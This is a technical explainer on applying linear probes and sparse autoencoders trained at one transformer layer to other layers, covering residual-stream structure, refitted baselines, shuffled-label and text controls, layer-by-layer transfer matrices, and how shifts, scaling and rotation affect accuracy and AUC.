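# Applying probes and sparse autoencoders trained at one transformer layer to other layers

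## What is reused when a probe or autoencoder is moved to another layer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers commonly use two tools to study these activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regressor that predicts one chosen property from an activation, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them, without needing a property chosen in advance.

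Researchers normally fit a probe or sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the activations of one layer, the source layer. Reusing it at another, the target layer, could save the compute needed to train one for every layer. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, put a single large SAE for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B at about a billion parameters, and a full set needs one for every layer. Another reason to try reuse is that some claims about models depend on it working. For example, anyone who speaks of "the" direction for truth in a model assumes that the direction holds at more than one layer.

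### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the vector at one token position as it enters layer l, and F stands for everything that layer computes. That is an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The running vector h is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

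*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of this design. It describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back.

The residual stream has the same width at every layer because each layer adds a vector to it, and only vectors of the same length can be added. In Pythia-160M, a small research model with 12 layers, that width is 768. A probe with 768 weights will therefore run at any of those layers and return a number, but the number may not be meaningful.

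The addition also ties the layers' coordinates together. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it and every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behavior. But the rotation would have to be the same at every layer, because h(l+1) includes h(l) unaltered. Two layers of one model therefore at least start from common coordinates, while two separately trained models of the same width can have unrelated ones.

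Some recent models replace the single residual stream with several. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which widen the residual stream, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports a model with four parallel streams. In such a model, each layer mixes the streams with a learned matrix before adding its output. Peng, Rai and colleagues warn in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. Each row and column of the mixing matrix sums to one, so mixing does not change the sum of the streams. However, if a probe is fitted to one of four streams, the next layer may move part of its signal into the other three.

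### What a probe computes

A linear probe has a weight vector w and an offset b, and its score for an activation h is

s = w·h + b

A regression probe uses s = w·h + b as its prediction. A classifier usually applies the logistic function σ to s, which gives σ(s), the estimated probability that the property holds. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) does this in its study of a small transformer trained on Sudoku. The usual cut-off of one half corresponds to s = 0.

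In a three-dimensional stream, for example, a probe might have w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. For h = (1.5, 0.5, 3), the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82, so the probe classifies h as positive. The third coordinate doesn't affect the score because its weight is zero.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths f, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation ĥ of the activation:

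f = act(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) give this form in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each entry of f belongs to one latent. A latent has an encoder direction (a row of W_enc), which detects it, and a decoder direction (a column of W_dec), which writes it back. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to the older "feature" to avoid confusing what an SAE has learned with the concepts the model is supposed to represent.

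The activation function, act, keeps most latents at zero. ReLU sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU, which *Gemma Scope* uses, learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A ReLU latent also has an implicit threshold. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) rewrites a latent with magnitude m and bias b so that it fires when the activation's projection onto the encoder direction exceeds t = −b/m, with a strength that grows from that point.

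In a small example, the stream has two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) in both encoder and decoder. The biases are zero and every JumpReLU threshold is 4.5. The activation (3.2, 4.1) produces encoder values of 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2. Only the last exceeds the threshold, so the decoder returns 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), which is close to the original activation.

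Now suppose that at a later layer the same activation has simply doubled in length, to (6.4, 8.2). All three latents fire, and the reconstruction is (12.64, 16.52), about twice what it should be. Had the activation shrunk by half, none would fire and the SAE would return zero. In both cases the directions are still exactly right. (A TopK SAE that keeps one latent would have coped here, because doubling every value does not change which is largest.)

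### What carries over unchanged

Frozen transfer means applying a probe or SAE at a target layer with none of its parameters changed. Ghilardi and colleagues call the same thing the zero-shot setting. It carries over more than a direction:

| Carried over | In a probe | In an SAE | Effect if it no longer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | w | rows of W_enc, columns of W_dec | The tool detects or reconstructs the wrong thing |
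| Offset | b | b_enc and b_dec | Scores shift together; reconstructions start from the wrong point |
| Thresholds | the cut-off on s | one per latent, explicit or set by its bias | Too many or too few positives, or active latents |
| Scale | length of w, any standardisation | size of the weights and thresholds | Values come out too large or small against fixed offsets and thresholds |

Standardisation is the easiest reused part to overlook. Many probes take activations that have been standardised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both computed at the source layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) moves probes between models at a fixed layer and states that it keeps the original model's mean and standard deviation. Recomputing them at the destination would be a different and easier test.

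A published SAE's scale may be hidden in its parameters. Lieberum and colleagues found that raw activation norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites in the model, so they divided the activations by a fixed number during training. They then folded that number into the SAE's parameters so that users need no normalisation step. Anyone who applies the SAE at another layer therefore also applies the source layer's scale, without seeing it. The difference in scale can be systematic, since Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that the mean length of the stream vector increases across layers in several models.

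### Why a direction might last, and why it might not

The update rule gives a reason for optimism. Follow a frozen probe from layer l to a later layer m, and its new score is the old score plus whatever the layers in between have added along w:

w·h(m) + b = [w·h(l) + b] + w·F(h(l)) + … + w·F(h(m−1))

If those layers add only vectors at right angles to w, the probe's score doesn't change. In the probe example above, a layer that adds (0.1, 0.2, −2) alters every coordinate of h but leaves the score at exactly 1.5. This could happen often because, as Elhage and colleagues note, an attention head works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of perhaps thousands, and different heads can write to entirely separate subspaces. They say information persists in its subspace unless another layer actively deletes it. *Talking Heads* describes two language models in which some layers write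 features into low-rank subspaces and later layers read them. This requires a feature's direction to last at least until the later layers read it.

Later layers can still write along w, however. If they add the same amount along w for every input, all scores shift equally, so the ranking of inputs stays the same but the old cut-off is wrong. If the amount varies between inputs, the ranking can change too. In the example, a layer that adds (−1.2, 0.3, 0) changes the score from 1.5 to −1.2 and the answer from yes to no. The model may also copy the information into a new direction and clear the old one. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such clearing in neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights. They suggest that clearing frees space in the stream, which is scarce because, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons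 as the stream has dimensions. Their detailed analysis covered only toy models with one or two attention layers. Their remark about persistence is an observation about the architecture, and they did not measure persistence in large models.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that adding a vector v to the stream at one layer does not, in general, change a later layer's activation by v or by some simple function of v, because every layer in between receives a changed input and responds to it nonlinearly. The sum in the equation above is exact, but each F in it depends on everything that came before. The paper also notes that even a network without residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, so the sum guarantees very little. It accepts that residual connections probably make it easier for a model to learn functions in which additive changes carry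 forward. On this view, whether a direction persists across layers can't be inferred from the architecture and has to be tested in each model.

Early tests gave reason for caution about moving a probe or autoencoder to another layer. Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on all layers at once, expecting latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. They found instead that, for a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer. Belrose and colleagues had already warned that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers, which they call representational drift and this report calls basis drift.

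### Four separate questions

A frozen probe's performance at a new layer is not enough to show whether the model uses the same representation of the property there, represents it differently, or has dropped it. People tend to infer the first from good performance and one of the other two from poor performance, but each inference combines questions that need separate tests.

To test whether the information is present at the target layer at all, one can train a new probe there, called a refitted probe, and measure its accuracy. Repeating this at every layer gives a per-layer accuracy curve. The curve cannot show that the direction stays the same across layers, because each point comes from a probe with its own weight vector w.

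Frozen transfer tests whether the information lies in the same direction at both layers, provided the metric does not depend on the probe's cut-off. AUC meets this condition because it is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying all scores by a positive number, does not change it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a lower value means the ranking is reversed.

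A probe's old threshold may fail even when its direction still works. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes to tell which digits were already in each row, column and box, using activations from the start of a puzzle, and applied them unchanged as the model filled in the grid. Accuracy fell towards zero, but AUC stayed at 1.0 in the middle layers, because the directions still separated the cases while the offsets had been fitted to a much emptier board. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found a milder version across 20 text domains. A compliance detector's average AUC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943 in a new domain, but a threshold set for 5% false positives produced 26 to 31% in the worst twentieth of cases. Both comparisons moved probes to new data rather than a new layer, but depth can shift scores in the same way, and accuracy alone would not distinguish such a shift from a lost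 direction.

The last question is whether the model uses the information at that layer. Probing can't show this, because it only reads the activations. The usual test is to intervene, for example by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream and checking whether the output changes.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran most of these tests on one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, and found that the results varied with depth. Their probes predict how much the model favours a task, as measured by its choices between pairs of tasks. Probes refitted at each layer already reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2 and did best from about layer 26 to layer 35. However, the directions from layers 2 to 17 were close to perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59, and a probe from one layer predicted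 well at the others only from about layer 26 onward. Steering with each layer's own probe direction had its main effect between layers 17 and 26 and almost none above layer 35. A probe from layer 30 can thus predict preferences well at layer 45, where steering hardly changes the model's choices. Perhaps the choice is already settled by then and the direction remains in the residual stream. The cross-layer scores are correlations, which ignore shifts and changes of scale, so they don't show whether a probe's old offset would still fit at a new layer.

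The gap between reading and use was wider in Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model that activates only part of its network for each token. Gilg and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.946 in Qwen, compared with 0.874 at the layer they steered in Gemma, but the steering effect was about 15 times smaller. The exact ratio is uncertain because the Qwen steering test was a pilot on ten pairs of tasks. However, even forty times the steering strength did not produce an effect like Gemma's.

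## Fitting a separate probe at every layer first

Fitting a separate probe at every layer gives a baseline accuracy for judging a frozen probe moved from another layer. If the refitted probe reaches 95% at the target layer, the frozen probe's accuracy can be compared with that figure. If both do badly, the frozen probe's failure is not evidence about whether the feature's direction changed between layers.

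Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They kept the network fixed and trained a linear classifier on each layer's output to predict the image's class. In ResNet-50, an image network with residual connections, probe error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block, rising only once, by one percentage point.

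Probe accuracy can rise from layer to layer even though no layer can add information about the image that was missing from its input. Alain and Bengio attribute the rise to the layers rearranging the information until a linear classifier can use it. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible the information is, which can increase while the amount of information falls. In transformers, accuracy can also rise because attention moves information between token positions. A probe on a language model often reads only one position, and a later layer's vector there can contain information from other positions that an earlier layer's vector lacked.

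### Procedure

Probes at every layer should use the same examples, split once into training, validation and test sets. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which studied 25 language models, used 70% of its data for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. Examples derived from the same original should all go in the same set. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) grouped its data by base question, so no question had variants in both the training and test sets. Accuracy can also depend on the number of training examples. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognise ten emotions from written descriptions, and increasing the training set from 80 to 320 examples per emotion raised accuracy from 58.7% to 63.6%.

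The token position also has to stay the same across layers. Li and Subramani used the last token of a word when the tokenizer had split it, while *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Either choice is reasonable, but curves from different positions are not comparable.

Regularisation is a penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting noise, and its strength should be chosen separately at each layer. Li and Subramani's linear probe was a ridge regression, whose weights are

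W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where each row of X is an activation, Y holds the labels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If every activation doubles in length, XᵀX grows fourfold, and the same λ has only a quarter of its former effect. As Lawson and colleagues found, the residual stream does tend to grow with depth. Li and Subramani kept λ at 0.01 throughout, so some of the difference they report between early and late layers could come from the penalty. The usual remedy is to try several values of λ on the validation set at each layer, or to standardise the activations layer by layer first.

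The way activations are scaled can change the finer conclusions. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, fitted 128 probes to four models to see at what depth 16 categories of prompt become readable. Changing the scaling preserved the broad differences between early and late categories but altered their exact order. The order from standardised activations had a rank correlation of 0.287 with the order from raw activations, and 0.101 with the order from activations scaled to unit length.

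If the curve is also used to pick a layer, the test data must play no part in the choice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* chose its layer using seven groups of training prompts, holding out each group in turn to score a simple classifier fitted on the other six. The best layer depended heavily on which prompts were in the training set, ranging from layer 27 to layer 45 for one 14-billion-parameter model. Often a wide range of layers does about equally well, so it is safer to report that range than a single "best layer".

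### Controls

A high score can come from the probe or from the text, with little contribution from the model. The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels and refit the probe, which should bring accuracy down to chance. In the emotion study, the probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, and chance was 10.0%.

A probe score from the best of many layers should be compared with the best layer's score under shuffled labels, because the best of many chance scores is above chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a medical question was correct. With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. The real probes scored 0.71 to 0.77, which is still above the best shuffled layer, though by a smaller margin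 than above the shuffled average.

Random labels can also expose memorisation. Li and Subramani assigned each word an arbitrary but consistent label and trained a probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this one. It was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection (tense, number and so on). It was close to zero for the lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, so the probe could learn arbitrary labels about as well as real lemmas.

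Neither of these controls shows how much of the score is available from the text alone. A probe fitted to the input embedding, before any layer has acted, or a classifier trained on the words themselves can measure this. In the emotion study, an embedding probe scored 54.5% and a classifier on weighted word counts (TF-IDF) scored 54.6%, compared with 63.6% for the best probe, at layer 11. About five sixths of that probe's advantage over chance was available without the model's layers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat such a text baseline by at least ten points, and the emotion probe would narrowly fail that test. By contrast, *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports a probe at layer 18 that identified nationality in every held-out case, while a text classifier scored 46%.

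Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison into a formula:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score that simple features of the input already achieve, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. With a ceiling of 100%, the emotion probe gets (63.6 − 54.6) / (100 − 54.6), or about 0.20. Garg applied the test to several well-known results, and some scored poorly. Published probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier on the conversation text alone reached 0.92 to 0.98. The floor is the same at every layer, so it doesn't change the shape of a curve across layers, only how much of the curve's height has to be explained by the model.

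The embedding baseline depends on which token position the probe reads. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested whether video-language models encode that they have enough evidence to answer. At the final text position, the embedding was the same token in every version of an item, so a probe there scored exactly 0.5. At the video positions, the embedding already contained visual features, so a probe could score well above 0.5. Many language-model probes read a final token that is the same in every prompt, such as a colon. Their scores start at chance at the embedding layer even when the property is obvious from the wording, so a text classifier is the better baseline.

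Fitting the same probes to an untrained copy of the network is a further check, because probe accuracy can rise over the first few layers even when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained digit classifier cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Four shapes and how to read them

Li and Subramani's inflection probes scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer in nearly every model. Inflection is often visible in the word itself ("walked", "jumps"), so it is probably present in the input embedding and stays easy to read at later layers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, found an AUC of about 0.99 from the first of 28 layers. Such a high score at the first layer may mean that the two sets of prompts differ in wording, which a text baseline would reveal.

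Information present in the input can also become harder to recover with a linear probe in later layers. In the same 25 models, linear probes for the lemma started at 0.8 to 1.0 and declined with depth, from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large. Selectivity was near zero, so these scores probably reflect how well a linear probe can identify the individual word. Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes nonlinear in later layers, but their evidence is mixed. They report in one place that small neural networks recovered lemmas better than linear probes did, and in another that linear probes did better by 0.2 to 0.5 in every language.

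A steady rise in probe accuracy across layers, above the text baseline, suggests that the network computes the property. A clear example is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, in which a move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The model's input is only a list of moves, so it has to compute the disc colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained this eight-layer model to predict legal moves, then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on 20 to 23% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% for linear probes on an untrained network. Small neural networks used as probes did far better, and their error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh.

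Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Linear probes for this target rose from 90.9% to 99.6%, while linear probes for black and white stayed near 75% after the first layer. The two targets differ only by whose turn it is. "Mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones, so recovering the colour means combining two facts in a way that no linear probe can. A flat, mediocre curve may therefore mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong labels. (The 90.9% stands in a column labelled as the embedding, but the embedding of one move could not reveal most of the board. It very likely belongs to the first layer's output.)

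Garg's floor supports this interpretation. A classifier that knows who placed each disc, but not which discs were later flipped, gets 80% of squares right when labeling them black, white or empty. The linear probe for that target scored 74%, so disc placement alone would explain its accuracy. For the relative target, the floor is 81% and the probe reached 99%, which requires some knowledge of the flips. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained the model again and also found that linear probes improved with depth. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) used the curve to choose to read the model's activations after layer 5.

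In a general-purpose language model, probe accuracy often peaks in the middle layers and then falls. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose over layers 1 to 20 and declined over layers 21 to 28. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models. In nine language models, the best place to probe was between 50% and 70% of the way up the network.

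That figure mostly describes the normalised activations entering each MLP. The peak was slight in the residual stream, where a probe at 60% depth beat one at the last layer by at most 1.3 percentage points, and was 1.1 points worse in the smallest Llama model. The middle layers are therefore a sensible default for the residual stream, but they don't guarantee a better probe.

Odonnat and colleagues note that Alain and Bengio's networks had been trained for a single task, which could explain why their curves kept improving to the end. When Odonnat and colleagues finetuned a vision model on the probe's own task, its curve also kept improving to the end. They also found that when probes were trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones, the best layer came earlier as the corruption grew. They showed this only for vision models, but an experiment on GPT-2 Small is consistent with it.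 In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) finetuned the model on arithmetic sequences, then stopped it after each layer and scored its answer. On sequences like those in training, accuracy reached 100% at layers 11 and 12. On sequences with a different modulus, it peaked at 57% at layer 10 and was only 41% at layer 12. A source layer chosen on one dataset may therefore be too late for another.

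Probe accuracy can fall at or near the last layer. The error of the neural-network probes of the Othello board rose from 1.7% after layer 7 to 4.6% after layer 8, and Bouwens saw a late drop in accuracy in Mistral-7B. The last layer prepares the next-token prediction, and the board state may no longer be useful once the model has computed which moves are legal.

Some drops at late layers reflect how the measure works more than how the model does. Chang and colleagues estimated the mutual information between each layer's activation and the correct next token, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In GPT-2 Small, it rose from 0.08 at layer 1 to 0.33 at layers 10 and 11, then dropped to 0.15 at layer 12. They interpret the drop as a shift from general features to memorised ones. Yet overall accuracy fell only from 71.7% to 70.5% between layers 11 and 12. The estimate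 depends on distances between activations, so it can fall when the last layer rearranges them, even if the answer is as easy to read as before.

### Equal accuracy, different directions

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the property to predict is +1 or −1. At layer 10, the first coordinate matches the property in 95% of examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. The second coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the property. The best probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and is right 95% of the time.

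Suppose the next layer adds (h₂ − h₁, h₁ − h₂) to each activation (h₁, h₂). This swaps the coordinates, so (1, −1) becomes (−1, 1). At layer 11, the property is in the second coordinate and the coin toss is in the first. Refitting the probe gives w = (0, 1), which again scores 95%. The curve is flat, but the two probe directions are perpendicular. The layer 10 probe's output at layer 11 depends only on the coin toss, so its accuracy and AUC are both 0.5.

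Probes can also be perpendicular when the information hasn't moved. Suppose instead that both coordinates match the property in the same 95% of examples, and that layer 11 adds only a little noise. A probe could then use either coordinate at either layer. Training with a penalty that favours zero weights could select the first coordinate at layer 10 and the second at layer 11. The probes would again be perpendicular, but the layer 10 probe would lose almost no accuracy at layer 11.

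In real activations, too, more than one direction can separate the classes within a single layer. *Beyond Fixed Directions* compared the trained probe's direction with the difference between the two class means. Both separated the classes almost perfectly at every layer, yet their average cosine similarity was 0.85, an angle of about 32 degrees. Probes trained at layers 10 and 11 may therefore differ even if the direction that separates the classes hasn't moved. To check whether it has, one has to run the layer 10 probe on layer 11's activations. The scores for every such pair of layers make up the transfer matrix.

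## Building and scoring a layer-by-layer transfer test

The transfer matrix has one row per source layer i and one column per target layer j. Its cell T(i,j) holds the score that layer i's probe achieves on layer j's activations. Filling it takes three steps:

1. Run every example through the model once, and save the residual stream after each layer at the same token position.
2. Fit a probe at each layer i, as for the per-layer accuracy curve. Save its weights and offset, along with any mean and standard deviation that standardise its inputs.
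3. Apply each saved probe, unchanged, to the test examples at every layer j, and enter the score in T(i,j).

Testing a 32-layer model requires 32 fitted probes and 1,024 scores, but each score takes only one multiplication of saved activations by a weight vector. The diagonal of the score matrix, where source and target are the same layer, is the per-layer accuracy curve. The same design works for SAEs, using reconstruction error and similar measures instead of probe scores.

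Off-diagonal cells need held-out examples as much as diagonal cells do. An example's layer 11 activation is its layer 10 activation plus the output of one layer, so a probe that has memorised the example at layer 10 may still classify it correctly at layer 11.

A sudden drop in the last column may come from the model's last normalisation step. In the Hugging Face versions of Qwen2 and Llama, the final entry in the list of hidden states has already passed through this step, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* points out. Every other entry is the raw residual stream. Saving the last layer's output directly avoids the problem.

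The design comes from a neuroscience method called temporal generalisation. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes training a classifier on brain recordings from one moment and testing it at every other moment. In one example, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that either matched or differed. Classifiers could distinguish the two cases between about 100 and 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound, but each worked only briefly around its own training time. The full matrix of training and test times therefore showed a series of different responses, where the diagonal alone, which tests each classifier at its own training time, would have suggested one long response.

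King and Dehaene also simulated a pattern that persists, a chain of different patterns, and a pattern that fades and later returns. All three can have the same diagonal, but they differ in the full matrix. The persistent pattern makes a solid square, the chain makes a narrow band along the diagonal, and the returning pattern adds patches away from it. For a transformer, a square would mean that those layers share a usable probe direction, and a narrow band would mean that the direction keeps changing. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* applied the matrix to a simulated deep network as well as to brain data. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the layers of Greek language models, where a late-layer probe scored below chance on early layers.

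### Comparing each cell with a refitted probe

A frozen probe's score needs a standard of comparison, and the best one is the refitted probe at the target layer. If R(j) is the refitted probe's score, the normalised score is

N(i,j) = (T(i,j) − chance) / (R(j) − chance)

A value of 1 means the frozen probe does as well as the refitted one, 0 means it performs at chance, and a negative value means it ranks examples the wrong way round. If the researcher trains all the probes the same way, R(j) is the diagonal cell T(j,j).

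Measuring how much of its original score a probe keeps mixes up the probe's fit with how readable the information is at the target. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.95 at its source and 0.70 at the target. It has lost more than half of its advantage over chance. But if a refitted probe also reaches only 0.70, then N is 1, and the frozen probe is as good as any linear probe the researcher could train there.

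Comparing the source and target AUCs can also overstate transfer. A probe with an AUC of 0.70 at its source layer and 0.75 at the target appears to have improved, but if the refitted probe reaches 0.95, N is only 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56.

Belrose and colleagues tested transfer with the tuned lens, a learned linear map plus an offset that turns an intermediate activation into a prediction of the next token. They define a lens's transfer penalty as its loss at the new layer minus its loss at the source layer, where it was trained. Because these predictions improve with depth, a lens moved to a later layer could have a small penalty even if a lens trained there would do much better.

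A poor source probe can produce a low N even if the direction hasn't changed. In the example where AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.75, layer i may have been so noisy that its probe learned a bad direction. *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates*, a study of brain recordings, avoids mistaking a poor probe for a changed direction by inferring a changing code only when an off-diagonal score is significantly below both matching diagonal scores. For layers, that means T(i,j) must be significantly lower than both T(i,i) and T(j,j).

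Noise can also make the matrix asymmetric. In King and Dehaene's simulations, a classifier trained on a strong signal and tested on a weak one did better than the reverse. T(i,j) and T(j,i) can therefore differ even if the direction is the same at both layers. A probe trained at a clean layer may also beat one refitted at a noisy layer, which makes N greater than 1.

N is unreliable when R(j) is close to chance. A frozen AUC of 0.51 against a refitted AUC of 0.52 gives N = 0.5, but both scores could be luck. Such cells are better left blank.

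### A worked example

Suppose that at the source layer the projection w·h has a mean of 0 for negative examples and 4 for positive ones. The two classes are equally large, and within each the projection is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The probe's threshold is 2, halfway between the means, which is equivalent to an offset of b = −2. The table gives the results of four changes at the target layer. None of the changes removes information, so a refitted probe would still have an accuracy of 97.7% and an AUC of 99.8%.

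| Change at the target layer | Class means | Standard deviation | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 4 | 1 | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Every projection rises by 4 | 4 and 8 | 1 | 51.1% | 99.8% |
| Every projection triples | 0 and 12 | 3 | 87.4% | 99.8% |
| The class difference rotates by 60 degrees | 0 and 2 | 1 | 73.9% | 92.1% |
| The class difference reverses | 0 and −4 | 1 | 48.9% | 0.2% |

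After the shift, nearly all negatives lie above the old threshold, so the probe classifies almost everything as positive. It gets the positives right but only 2.3% of the negatives, for an average accuracy of about 51%. The AUC stays the same because the shift doesn't change the ranking of the examples.

Tripling the scale leaves the negatives centred on 0 but spreads them out, so about a quarter of them exceed the threshold of 2. Shrinking the projections would reduce accuracy more. If each fell to a third of its size, the positives would centre on 1.33 with a standard deviation of 0.33, only 2.3% of them would reach the threshold, and accuracy would drop to 51%.

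For the rotation, the example assumes equal noise in all directions. A probe measures only the part of the class difference that lies along w. When the difference rotates by an angle θ, the classes are 4 cos θ standard deviations apart along w. At 60 degrees they are two standard deviations apart, and some examples change places in the ranking. At 90 degrees the AUC would be 50%.

The reversal moves the positives to −4, below the negatives, so almost every example falls under the threshold and accuracy is about 49%. The probe still separates the classes under both the reversal and the shift, with AUCs of 0.2% and 99.8%, but on accuracy alone it would seem to have lost the information in both cases.

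King and Dehaene prefer AUC to accuracy because a classifier tested away from its training time may put every trial in the same class. The Sudoku probes of Kniazev and Fijalkow failed only on accuracy, in much the same way. But someone who plans to use the probe with its old threshold also needs the accuracy, so both matrices are worth reporting. For a regression probe, the corresponding metrics are correlation and mean squared error.

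AUC has a weakness of its own, which is that it bunches up near 1. In the rotation example N is 0.42/0.50, or about 0.85, although the separation between the classes along w has halved. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* handles this by converting AUC into a separation d′, the distance between the class means in standard deviations:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

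where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The frozen probe's d′ divided by the refitted probe's gives the share of the separation that the frozen probe keeps. In the rotation example this is 2/4, which equals cos 60°. The formula assumes normal distributions with equal spread, and d′ becomes infinite at an AUC of exactly 1, so it is most useful for AUCs that are high but not perfect.

Real activations don't have equal noise in all directions, so the cosine can be a poor predictor of how much class separation a probe keeps. When the same study moved probes from base models to distilled ones, the class difference rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. The cosine predicted that the probes would keep 82 to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88 to 98%.

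### Preparing the activations

The strict test uses raw activations and the source layer's mean and standard deviation. It shows what happens when someone reuses a probe without any adjustment, so it should come first. If the probe fails, repeating the test with adjusted activations can help show why.

Re-centring subtracts the target layer's mean activation and adds the source layer's. It needs activations from the target layer but no labels. Belrose and colleagues note that a layer's output may be far from zero on average, so the stream's mean can move with depth, which is a reason to expect re-centring to help. In the worked example, re-centring removes the shift exactly and restores accuracy to 97.7%.

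Re-centring can also cause errors if the two means come from different mixtures of examples. Suppose nothing has changed between the layers, but only 10% of the target sample is positive, compared with half of the source sample. The mean projection is then 0.4 at the target and 2 at the source. Re-centring adds 1.6 to every projection, and about a third of the negatives end up above the threshold. Computing both means from the same examples avoids this.

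After the projections triple, re-centring alone restores accuracy to 97.7%, because it puts the threshold back halfway between the classes. But without rescaling, the spread is still three times too large, so the probe's estimated probabilities are too extreme, and a threshold chosen for a particular false-positive rate will no longer give that rate. A regression probe's predictions would also be too spread out.

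Multiplying every activation by one number, such as the ratio of average lengths at the two layers, corrects the scale and keeps the probe's direction. Standardising each coordinate separately with the target layer's statistics can change the direction. A probe with weights w on standardised inputs has the direction w/σ in raw activations, where σ contains each coordinate's standard deviation. If w = (1, 1) and the standard deviations are (1, 1) at the source and (1, 10) at the target, switching to the target's values turns the raw direction from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1), a change of 39 degrees. The AUC may go up or down, but it no longer measures how well the original direction transfers.

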